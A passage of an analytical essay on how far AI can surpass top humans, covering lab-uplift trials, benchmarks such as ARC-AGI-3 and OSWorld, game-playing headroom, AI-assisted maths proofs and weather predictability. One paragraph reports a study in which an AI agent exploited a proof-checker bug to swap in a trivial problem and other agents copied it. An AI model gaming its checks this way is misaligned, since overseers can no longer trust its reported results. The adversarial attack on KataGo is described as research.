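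The main measure was how many people completed three linked tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) did so. So few people finished that the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate effect on this measure. Other measures favoured AI. Among people with AI, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of those without it, and a larger share completed the step in question at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored. A combined analysis estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

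In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI ordered materials sooner but were not right more often. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show how to do things that are hard to describe.

The trial measured how much AI helped beginners, and an expert might have got better answers from the same models. Those models are also more than a year old. The results are fairly good evidence that high scores on written biology tests overstate how much AI helps in practice, but weak evidence that they always will.

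AI's contribution to laboratory science can also be hard to judge. Suppose a research group studies an enzyme for years and shares its unpublished results with an AI, which then works out what the enzyme does. That would suggest that AI can speed up the last steps of the research, but it would be much weaker evidence that AI can replace the years of experiments that came first.

Robots have tended to do best at skills they can practise in simulation. In 2023 Kaufmann and colleagues reported that Swift, a drone that learned to race mostly in a simulator, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. A simulator can model flight well and score any number of laps, but cloth, food and clutter are much harder to simulate. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen, but it often made mistakes at chores that most adults find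 easy. Both results are old for this field, so they are better evidence of which skills come first than of what robots can do now. For drug design, the important question is whether robots can run a laboratory. Until they can, an AI chemist has to wait for people to do the lab work as well as for the chemical reactions themselves.

### Scoring what people cannot judge

Even at work that needs no experiments, AI might stop improving once its results are too good for people to assess. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem. Developers can still compare AI with human experts on most tasks, but that comparison stops being useful when AI passes the experts. Testing a system against DeepMind's definition of ASI would be impractical because it would occupy thousands of experts for ten years. Genewein and colleagues say nobody knows how to design a finite, usable test of general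 ability above the human level. Without one, developers couldn't tell which changes made a system more capable overall, and progress could slow or stop.

Individual games avoid this problem because programs can play one another. In late 2023 the chess program Stockfish was rated 3545 and Magnus Carlsen, the best human player, 2839. At those ratings, Carlsen would be expected to score about two points in a hundred games. Such ratings work however far the programs get ahead of people. Genewein and colleagues suggest extending the idea by having AI systems compete with one another or set problems for one another to solve. Developers could also measure how far a system can compress data, which requires finding the patterns in it. Or they could judge AI by the scientific progress it makes, but then the scores would be rare and slow to arrive.

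Automatic scores can also be wrong. Genewein and colleagues describe a study by Paglieri and colleagues (2026) in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Some agents copied the trick, while others protested and tried to alert the organisers. Researchers can fix a bug like this once they notice it, but they will find it harder to notice when nobody knows what a good answer looks like.

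The best-known example of a hidden weakness comes from Go, where the score is exact and a program can play itself endlessly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Human amateurs could easily beat this new program, but it won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It let KataGo surround some of its stones with a ring, then surrounded that ring, and KataGo didn't detect the threat until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and beat a leading program in 14 of 15 games.

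In a follow-up, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three repairs: training programs on examples of the trick, training them against a series of new attackers, and using a different type of neural network. Some stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same trick.

So a system can still have gaps after unlimited practice with an exact score. Human players might have similar weaknesses, but nobody has trained an attacker on millions of games against one person whose habits never changed. KataGo is still far better than people in ordinary games. Weaknesses like this matter most in work such as diplomacy or computer security, where intelligent opponents look for them, and less in drug research, where there is no such opponent.

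### The abstraction barrier

The abstraction barrier, the idea that systems trained on human concepts may be unable to form fundamentally new ones, would matter most in science. Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the DeepMind report and formulated the idea, argues that computation alone can't discover basic new concepts, because something that experiences the physical world must first connect that world to symbols. Language models learn from text in which people have already made that connection, so they inherit concepts such as force and causality, which people formed over a long history of observing and testing. If Lerchner is right, AI's rapid progress on tests shows that it is mastering what people can already define and check, and the progress may slow once it has mastered that.

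Genewein and colleagues doubt that a model trained only on texts from before Newton could reach general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. They are probably right, but no person could have done it from those texts either. Developing the theory took many people more than two centuries, working with telescopes and laboratories. The thought experiment is a good reason to doubt that reading alone is enough, but it doesn't show that AI is worse than people at forming concepts.

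Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a fairer test, which is to give an AI the information that Einstein had in the early 1900s and see whether it comes up with general relativity. In 2025 he said that AI clearly couldn't. The test would be hard to run properly, because models now learn from far more text than people had written by then. Genewein and colleagues relate the test to the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing field and creating a new way of thinking. They place most of AI's achievements so far in the first two groups, including AlphaFold's protein structures and Move 37, a move that surprised expert Go players in a 2016 match.

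Lerchner's claim about experience is philosophical, and many people would reject it, but the practical worry doesn't depend on it. Genewein and colleagues suggest interactive learning as a possible remedy. A system that learned from sensors and its own experiments might form concepts that no text contains, but it could test them only as fast as it could run experiments.

They also point out that large groups of AI systems might become far more capable than humans even if the barrier kept each system at about human level. Such a group would be extremely good at work that relies on existing concepts. For example, in 1850 it might have tested every known remedy for smallpox without ever coming up with the idea of a virus.

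### Unfamiliar games

The games in *ARC-AGI-3* test on a small scale whether AI can work out something new. Each game shows a grid of coloured cells and gives no instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and how to win. The designers avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, which makes knowledge from text much less useful. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game was eligible only if at least two of them solved it completely.

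The score for a level depends on how many actions the AI takes compared with a fairly efficient person:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI scores 1 percent. The foundation stops a system after about five times the human number of actions, and a system that finished every level just before that limit would score about 4 percent. When the test appeared in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.5 percent, so the model must have failed most levels rather than solved them slowly.

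Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test), according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 99.9 percent with a second harness, which keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses it when it gets long.

Memory makes a great difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two features greatly improved the scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 percent with the second harness even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. So some of what looked like an inability to learn was forgetting caused by the test setup. But GPT-5.6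 Sol scored only 7.8 percent with the standard harness, so most of the rise to Astra's 62.7 percent came from a better model.

Astra also needed less exploration than people. With the second harness, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI learned to solve the games. Astra invented a compact notation for each game's objects, rules and plans. The notation is some evidence against a strong version of the abstraction barrier, although human designers had made the rules simple enough for people to discover in a few minutes.

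The people in this comparison were ordinary members of the public, and each human attempt cost about $13. The 99.9 percent run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of 55 games.

The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, so they are checkable tasks. Developers can generate millions of similar puzzles, have a model solve them and train it on the solutions. The foundation believes that this happened with its two earlier tests, intentionally or not. As evidence, it reports that Google's Gemini 3 used those tests' numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the numbering was not in its prompt. In the new test, the private games differ more from the public ones, which makes such preparation harder but not impossible. Astra's result therefore fits the view that AI improves fastest at checkable tasks at least as well as it fits the view that AI will soon catch up everywhere.

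### Long tasks on a computer

AI has been less successful at ordinary office work. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark by XLANG Lab and collaborators, contains 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the AI has to file an expense claim. It must read the rules, find receipts in an email account and charges in a bank account, and look up personal details in an old report. A new email may then change what it should claim, and it must ask the user about an inconsistency before submitting the form.

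The best system in the original tests, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6 percent of the tasks. Its average partial score was 54.8 percent, so it often did much of a task but missed something essential. On the first version of OSWorld, where a typical task takes a person two minutes, leading systems had reached 79 to 83 percent.

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 completed 20 to 24 percent of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. The systems could operate the programs and write code, but they forgot requirements, missed information that arrived partway through and guessed when they should have asked. They spent less than 7 percent of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes. More computation mainly raised their partial scores.

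The lack of a score can't explain these results, because each task has about 27 checks on average, most of them automatic. If AI improves fastest at checkable tasks, it should get better at this work quickly, and it seems to be doing so. Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists later completion rates of 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 32 percent for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. It also lists 41.7 percent for Claude Fable 5.1, but Anthropic changed the tasks and the grading for that run. The benchmark has also changed between releases, so even the first two figures are only roughly comparable with the original ones.

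The systems also had different weaknesses. GPT-5.5 had higher partial scores than Opus 4.7 on tasks that required visual precision (51 to 44), while Opus 4.7 had higher partial scores on tasks that required checking with the user at the right times (52 to 43). A company could cover some of these gaps by using both, but that would help less on tasks that depend on unstated or changing information, where all the systems were weak.

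### Whether the gaps close or move

The first ARC test stayed difficult for AI for about five years, and the third for less than six months. The foundation designs each test around what people can do and AI can't, and it is already considering what the next one should measure. OSWorld similarly replaced its two-minute tasks with tasks 48 times as long. As long as researchers keep looking for things AI does badly, there will be a new test with low scores, so low scores on the newest test are weak evidence of a lasting gap.

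High scores on an old test can mislead too. The longer tasks showed that AI was not close to being able to do office work on a computer, even though it scored about 80 percent on the first OSWorld.

How long a gap lasts probably depends on its cause. A change of settings removed much of the gap on ARC-AGI-3. Long computer tasks have automatic checks and obvious commercial value, so developers have the means and a reason to make AI better at them. Genewein and colleagues add that as AI takes over more work, the tasks that still need people become bottlenecks, which increases the pressure to automate them.

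Money can pay for better tests and more data, but it can't show next week what a drug does over twenty years or settle what counts as a good foreign policy. Gaps in AI's abilities therefore seem likely to last longest where results are slow, rare or disputed. But people learn badly from such results too. A diplomat may take part in only a few major negotiations in a career and never find out what would have happened otherwise. An AI could study every negotiation on record, and to get ahead of people it would only have to learn more from this poor evidence than they do.

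### How many gaps are too many

AI could have a few lasting gaps and still count as far-superhuman, since DeepMind's definition only requires it to be ahead on virtually all tasks. The number of gaps matters less than how much other work depends on the missing abilities. An AI that couldn't notice its own mistakes would do worse on nearly every long project, whereas poor taste in poetry would affect only a few.

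The formula for experiments also applies here. If AI does 95 percent of a project 100 times as fast as people do, and the remaining 5 percent goes no faster than before, the whole project runs about 17 times as fast. If 20 percent goes no faster, the project runs only about five times as fast.

It also matters whether AI matches people or is worse than them at the parts of a project where it isn't far ahead. If it does the remaining 5 percent as well as people, it can complete the project alone and still be far ahead of them overall. If it does that part badly, people have to step in. People and AI together would then achieve far more than people do today, but the AI wouldn't have outperformed anyone at the whole task. For example, an AI that designed superb molecules and predicted side effects only as well as an experienced doctor could outperform a large drug company, but one that regularly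 missed dangerous side effects could not, however good its molecules were.

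## How much room lies above the best humans

How far AI can get ahead on a task depends on how much room there is to do better than the best humans. Tic-tac-toe has none. AI Impacts notes that booking a table has very little, since a machine can only get the same table sooner or more cheaply. At five minutes a call, a million bookings take more than 40 years of full-time work. Saving that time could be worth a lot of money, but it wouldn't make the machine better than people at getting tables.

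### Chess

Chess players use the Elo system, which turns a difference in ratings into a forecast of results. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Magnus Carlsen's 2882, from 2014, is the highest rating any person has reached. The best programs now have ratings of about 3,650 on the lists that testers compile from games between programs. The gap is 768 points:

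E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−768/400)) ≈ 0.988

Carlsen at his best should therefore score about 1.2 points in a hundred games, probably from two or three draws. Anicker (2025) writes in *When machines take over*, a study of professional chess, that no elite player could hope to win a single game against the best program.

The formula assumes that both ratings are on the same scale, but they aren't quite. Carlsen's rating comes from games against people and a program's from games against other programs, and people and programs have hardly played each other in serious games for almost twenty years. Even if the programs' ratings are 200 points too high, Carlsen would still lose heavily, scoring 3.7 points in a hundred games instead of 1.2.

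A large group of people would probably not do much better than Carlsen. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, won a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from strong young players.

Narayanan and Kapoor attribute chess programs' lead over humans to speed, but judgment matters too. According to Anicker, a grandmaster may consider 100 positions per turn and a program more than 10 million. In 2019, however, Leela Chess Zero, a program based on AlphaZero's method, beat the best conventional program while examining about a thousandth as many positions, because it was better at judging which ones were worth examining. It still examined far more positions than a grandmaster does.

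The best programs are not perfect either. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an EA Forum essay, cites 1,200 games against the program Stockfish, of which AlphaZero lost 24. Most experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, a perfect player would have lost none of those games.

Draws make it hard to tell how much room remains. Today's top programs draw most of their games against one another from the normal starting position, so tournament organisers use lopsided openings to get more decisive results. If a perfect player beat the best program once in ten games and drew the rest, it would score 55 percent, a lead of only 35 Elo points. On the Elo scale, there seems to be plenty of room above people but little above the programs.

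Endgame tables give exact answers for a small part of chess. To build them, a computer works backwards from every possible checkmate to find the result of perfect play from each position. The tables now cover all positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings. In one of these positions, the winning side needs 549 moves to force checkmate.

People make mistakes even in much simpler endings. In the late 1970s the grandmaster Walter Browne played a king and queen against a king and rook, with the defender's moves coming from a table. He could have forced a win in 31 moves but failed to win within the 50 that the rules allow. After studying the ending he tried again, and won on the 50th move.

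In draughts (checkers), people came much closer to perfect play. Marion Tinsley, the best player on record, lost about seven games between 1950 and his death in 1995. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the game is a draw if both sides play perfectly, so a perfect player could seldom have beaten him.

The EA Forum essay also tries to measure AlphaZero's lead in chess pieces. It estimates AlphaZero's rating at about 3,500 and the value of a pawn at about 200 points. By that estimate, AlphaZero would play at about 1,500 without its queen, and a grandmaster rated 2,500 should beat it easily. This figure is extrapolated rather than tested, and a pawn may not be worth the same at every level. Programs trained to play with a handicap have since beaten grandmasters in fast games despite starting without a knight. Still, the essay is surely right that some disadvantages are too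 large for any amount of intelligence to overcome.

### Go

In October 2015 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. Five months later it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, beat the version that had played Lee 100–0. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. The free program KataGo later reached superhuman strength in Go with much less computing power.

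DeepMind's ratings put AlphaGo Zero 1,446 Elo points above the version that beat Lee Sedol. Under the Elo formula, the older program should win about one game in 4,000 against it. But these ratings come largely from games between related programs, and such games can exaggerate differences in strength.

Go has a more tangible measure of the gap, because the weaker player can start with extra stones on the board. In January 2018 the Chinese program Fine Art gave two stones to Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, and still won. By common estimates, the best professionals need two or three stones to have an even chance against the strongest programs. Three stones are worth roughly 35 points on a board of 361, so the programs' lead in points is much smaller than their results suggest. They win practically every game without a handicap because finishing half a point ahead is enough to win. In work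 where the value of a result rises gradually with its quality, an equally small improvement could be worth much less.

Before AI, Go professionals often guessed that they would need a handicap of three or four stones against a perfect player. If they were right, Go programs have closed most of the gap between the best professionals and perfect play, but not all of it, since the programs still have exploitable weaknesses.

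A long plateau in human performance is weak evidence of a limit, even on what people can do. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a Go program to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves hardly changed for decades, then improved after AlphaGo appeared.

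### Computing power and perfect play

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how playing strength rises with computing power and where it stops rising. He used Hex, a game without draws in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. An existing program could play perfectly on boards up to nine cells wide, so Jones knew exactly how far his own programs were from perfect play.

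He used AlphaZero's method to train programs with different amounts of computing power. Programs trained with very little played no better than at random. Beyond a certain point, strength rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in computing power, so a program with twice its opponent's computing power won about 70 percent of the time. Strength then levelled off as play became perfect.

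Larger boards had more headroom. Each extra row and column added about 500 points to the distance between random and perfect play, and multiplied the computing power needed for perfect play by about seven. If that held all the way from a board nine cells wide to one of 19, perfect play would take about 280 million times as much computing power:

7¹⁰ ≈ 280 million

If effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would increase that much in about eight and a half years. This estimate goes far beyond the boards Jones tested, but it shows how a game can have a definite ceiling that AI would take many years to reach.

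Genewein and colleagues describe a similar pattern in AI scaling generally, with fast improvement followed by an eventual plateau. Jones could check that the plateau in Hex was the best possible play because he had a perfect player for comparison. Nobody has a perfect performer to compare against for most tasks, so a plateau in those could equally mean that progress stalled below the limit.

### How long AI took to cross the human range

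Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that the distance between a dull person and Einstein is tiny on the scale of possible minds, so AI might pass through the human range very quickly. Games provide some evidence on this.

| Game | Amateur level | Victory over a top player or team | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | 1962: Arthur Samuel's program beats a strong amateur | 1994: Chinook wins the world title after Tinsley withdraws through illness | 32 years |
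| Chess | 1967: Mac Hack enters human tournaments | 1997: Deep Blue beats Kasparov | 30 years |
| Go | 2008: MoGo beats a professional who gives it nine stones | 2016: AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | 8 years |
| Dota 2, a team video game | June 2018: OpenAI Five beats amateur teams | April 2019: OpenAI Five beats the world champions | 10 months |

These times are only roughly comparable, because MoGo already played at a strong amateur level in 2008 and the Dota 2 matches used a reduced set of characters. But in draughts and chess, the range of human skill was clearly not narrow compared with the pace of progress at the time.

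In chess and Go, the range of human skill is wider than the gap between the best humans and the best programs. About 1,900 Elo points separate a chess novice rated 1,000 from Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and fewer than 800 separate Carlsen from the best programs. In Go, a beginner would need a handicap of more than 30 stones against a top professional, who needs two or three against the best programs.

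AI can nevertheless cross a wide range of human skill quickly once developers have a good method. AlphaZero went from random moves to outplaying Stockfish in about four hours of training, using thousands of specialised chips. How long AI takes to cross the range therefore depends at least as much on the available methods and computing power as on how much people differ in skill.

### Proteins and algorithms

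Predicting protein structure is one of the few scientific tasks with a long record of blind tests. Every two years since 1994, the organisers of a contest called CASP have asked research groups to predict the shapes of proteins from their sequences, before the shapes measured in laboratories are published. The main score, from 0 to 100, reflects how much of a predicted structure lies close to its measured position.

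For about a decade before AlphaFold, the best groups' scores on the hardest proteins stayed at about 40. AlphaFold raised this to almost 60 in 2018, and its successor reached 87 in 2020, with a median of 92 across all the proteins. Jumper and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly Accurate Protein Structure Prediction with AlphaFold* that the successor's typical error was about a third of the next best method's. The competition's organisers considered scores above about 90 comparable to laboratory measurements, so there was little room left to improve.

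But compared with a laboratory, AlphaFold mainly gets the same result sooner and more cheaply. Working out one structure by experiment can take months or years. By 2022 DeepMind had published over 200 million predicted structures, about a thousand times as many as laboratories had determined in five decades. Chemists designing a drug can therefore usually see the shape of the protein they want to block.

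Other scored problems seem to have much less room. Novikov and colleagues (2025) described AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to a program and an automatic test keeps the best ones. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply certain four-by-four tables of numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. Across more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution on about 75 percent and improved on it on about 20 percent. The matches could mean that people had already found the best answer, or that the system wasn't good enough to find a better one.

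### Open problems in mathematics

Research mathematics has no maximum score, so researchers test AI on problems that people have tried and failed to solve. Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath Erdős consists of 68 statements based on questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on these problems, chose the ones that seemed hardest and most interesting among those still open in August 2026. The AI must write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

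Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and four other models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five in all. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but all attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved.

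The Lean requirement makes the test harder than ordinary mathematics. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its written proof was 18 pages long and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mostly because the written proof could cite a deep theorem that nobody had yet put into Lean. So a model might find a proof, but the money might run out before it finishes translating the proof into Lean.

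Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, that OpenAI published together that month. The count includes any solutions by people, and OpenAI did not work within Epoch AI's budget, but it is still strong evidence that better methods could solve a quarter of these problems. Many of the manuscripts have Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, according to TNW's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

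OpenAI's best-known claim concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, the subject of one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time while a smooth outside force acts on it. The official problem allows such a force. About 10,000 copies of an internal model, working together, reached the result about 88 hours after the first agents started. Astra then took 17 hours to produce and check a Lean version of the proof.

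OpenAI's staff helped to direct the work. They assigned different versions of the problem to different groups of agents, moved agents to the most promising problem and had the groups' best ideas collected and shared. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes the result as the joint work of mathematicians and AI models. So the result doesn't clearly show what AI can do alone.

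A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) that the proof's Lean code often assumes stronger conditions than the written paper does, and so doesn't guarantee that the paper is correct. Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The Clay institute said the problem had "apparently been settled", according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, but it will consider a prize only after the proof has been in print for at least two years and mathematicians generally accept it.

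On 20 November Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic claimed to have proved that the same kind of breakdown can happen without any outside force. They had not released a file of numerical data that one key step depends on, so other mathematicians could not yet check the whole proof.

The best-verified result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge released the proof the same day after working with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it within a day. By then, dozens of people had compiled its 17 million lines of code, two independent tools had confirmed that the code proves the right statement, and several separate checkers had accepted the proof. But by early December, nobody fully understood it. Hindustan Times'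 *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge chose the general approach but wrote that Claude then "far outpaced me".

The length of the code is weak evidence of how far the argument is beyond people. The Erdős proof took about 67,000 lines of Lean for each written page. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe most of the fundamental forces, and OpenAI's proof that the theory rests on sound mathematics took fewer than 900 lines per page. At those rates, 17 million lines could correspond to anything from about 250 pages to almost 20,000.

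It is also unclear whether people would eventually have found such proofs. Five physicists accepted the Yang–Mills proof on 10 November after checking that the Lean code matched the problem, although they don't claim to fully understand the written version, which OpenAI has not released. The proof builds on Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes the physicist Edward Witten as believing that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. If he is right, AI found the proof before people did, but people could have found it too. Witten thinks a solution to the other half of the problem, which has no such groundwork, is still far off.

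### What carries over

Games show that the best human performance is not a natural limit. Thousands of gifted people had studied chess and Go for centuries, with high stakes and clear results, and still played well below what was possible. It would be surprising if people were close to the limit in every other field.

But games have fixed rules and perfect feedback, and so does mathematics written in Lean. Researchers can measure how much room lies above the best humans only where they can score results, and those are also the tasks on which developers can train AI most easily. The measured cases are therefore a biased sample. They can't settle whether Narayanan is right that most tasks are unlike chess, because nobody has comparable measurements for running a company or negotiating a treaty.

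The cases also differ in whether AI surpassed people by finding new strategies or by using known ones more consistently. According to the EA Forum essay, AlphaZero found no secret shortcuts in chess. It rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries, and mostly did what good players do, but more consistently. The essay predicts that a superintelligence would improve fusion reactors or paperclip factories in the same way. Anicker agrees that Leela rediscovered many human principles, but adds that it also used strategies completely unknown in professional chess. A comment on the essay objects that richer games leave more room for surprising strategies. Perfect play in tic-tac-toe includes none, chess programs found some and Go programs found more, so there might be even more to find in work with far more possible strategies than Go. Jones's finding that larger boards have more headroom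 supports this, but it doesn't show that real work resembles a larger board. A task can have countless possible strategies and still depend mostly on chance or on information that nobody has.

Speed can still matter on tasks where the result can't improve much. If AI finds in a month the molecule that a drug company would have found in ten years, the molecule is no better, but the AI could find 120 such molecules in those ten years. The best of them would probably be better than the company's if there were a reliable way to compare them. Without a reliable comparison, the company would have a much longer list of candidates and no better idea of which to test in patients.

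## Whether AI can out-predict and out-persuade trained humans

Researchers can score how well people and AI predict events and change people's minds, two skills that running a company or negotiating a treaty depends on. Nobody has a good way to score that work as a whole. Narayanan and Kapoor chose both skills as test cases for their view that people are already close to the limit on many tasks. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people "to act against their own self-interest".

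An AI that only matched trained people would not refute either prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor also admitted that they hadn't decided how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience or stating probabilities that don't match how often things happen. *AI is not normal technology* called both predictions baseless and said they were already being falsified, but the best humans were still about 20 percent ahead in the forecasting evidence it cited.

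### How far ahead anyone can see

Chaos limits forecasts because small errors keep growing. If they double at a steady rate, better measurements extend the forecast by

extra time = doubling time × log₂(improvement in accuracy)

Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, measured this growth in a conventional weather model, which solves the equations of physics. They ran it repeatedly from slightly different starting points. When the differences were as large as today's measurement errors, their energy grew about 1.7-fold a day. Energy rises with the square of an error's size, so the errors themselves doubled about every 2.6 days. At that rate, measurements a thousand times as accurate would extend the forecast by almost four weeks:

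2.6 × log₂(1,000) ≈ 26 days

The real gain would be much smaller, because tiny errors grow faster than large ones. When Selz and Craig made the starting errors a thousand times smaller, the errors grew rapidly within hours, mostly in storms, and then spread to larger weather systems. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense. Their figures imply that such errors would grow back to today's size in roughly five days, so better measurements would extend forecasts by about five days, not 26.

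If each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the last, there can be a limit to how far ahead we can forecast, however good the measurements. For example, if one tenfold improvement added five days and the next two and a half, with the gain halving each time, all possible improvements together would add only ten days. Meteorologists generally put the limit for day-by-day forecasts at about two weeks, and thinking harder about the same measurements can't extend it.

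### AI and the two-week limit

Machine-learning weather models learn from about 40 years of weather records, and the best now outperform physics-based models on many measures with a tiny fraction of the computing power. Selz and Craig tested one of them, Pangu-Weather, and found that tiny errors grew no faster in it than large ones. If that were true of the real atmosphere, weather would be predictable without limit. Their 2026 follow-up, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested six AI models. Some showed no butterfly effect, the rapid growth of small errors that limits how far ahead weather can be predicted. In the others, small errors did grow quickly, but only because of numerical noise, which for some models depended on the type of computer chip.

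Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the limit itself. They used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, to forecast from 732 starting times in 2020. They compared each forecast with the weather that followed and adjusted the starting conditions until the forecast fitted better. This cut the average error at ten days by 86 percent. When they fitted the forecasts over longer periods, the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days.

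The two teams disagree largely because they tested different things. Vonich and Hakim adjusted GraphCast's starting conditions using knowledge of how the weather turned out, which a forecaster doesn't have. They showed that some starting conditions let GraphCast follow the real weather for a month, but they leave open whether anyone could find those conditions in time. Some of the adjustments also compensated for GraphCast's own faults, and the same starting conditions reduced Pangu-Weather's error by at most 21 percent. Because AI models lack the butterfly effect, a tiny initial adjustment can still steer their forecasts weeks later. In the real atmosphere, other small disturbances would have swamped it by then.

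In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) adjusted GraphCast itself and left the starting conditions alone. This worked about as well, so a good fit doesn't prove they had found the true state of the atmosphere. They then accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it improved both models' forecasts. The gap between the two models' gains fell from 64 percent to 10 percent, which suggests part of the correction was real.

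*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why AI weather models forecast accurately and why they don't show the butterfly effect. The weather records they learn from leave out small, fast processes. A model trained on these records learns how such processes usually affect the large-scale weather but doesn't have to simulate them, so it avoids their rapidly growing errors. The researchers tested this on a simple mathematical system with eight slow variables and 256 fast ones. AI trained on coarse records of the slow variables forecast them well. AI trained on all the variables reproduced something like the butterfly effect, and its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. Similarly, the version of Pangu-Weather that forecasts in 24-hour steps gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that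 uses one-hour steps gives them for only two.

AI has given forecasters a better way to approach the limit, but there is no good evidence that it has moved the limit. Physics-based experiments that Vonich and Hakim cite put the limit at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and somewhat over 20 in the tropics. If these figures are right, even a perfect forecaster could predict the weather only about twice as far ahead as today's models do. That would be extremely valuable to farmers and airlines, but it would be a far smaller lead than chess programs have over people.

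### Predicting people's lives

No equation gives the limit on how well human affairs can be predicted, so researchers have to infer it from how well the best methods do. *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020) reports one such attempt, the Fragile Families Challenge. It used data from a long-running study of more than 4,000 children born in large American cities around 2000. The organisers gave 160 teams thousands of facts about each family, covering the child's birth to age nine. The teams predicted six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They could see the outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers scored them on families whose outcomes they hadn't seen.

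The measure was

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions / squared error of always guessing the average)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and one no better than guessing the average outcome for everyone scores 0. The best teams scored about 0.2 on grades and on material hardship, and about 0.05 on the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 reduces the typical error by 11 percent. A simple statistical model with four variables, which social scientists could have built decades earlier, did almost as well as the best machine-learning models.

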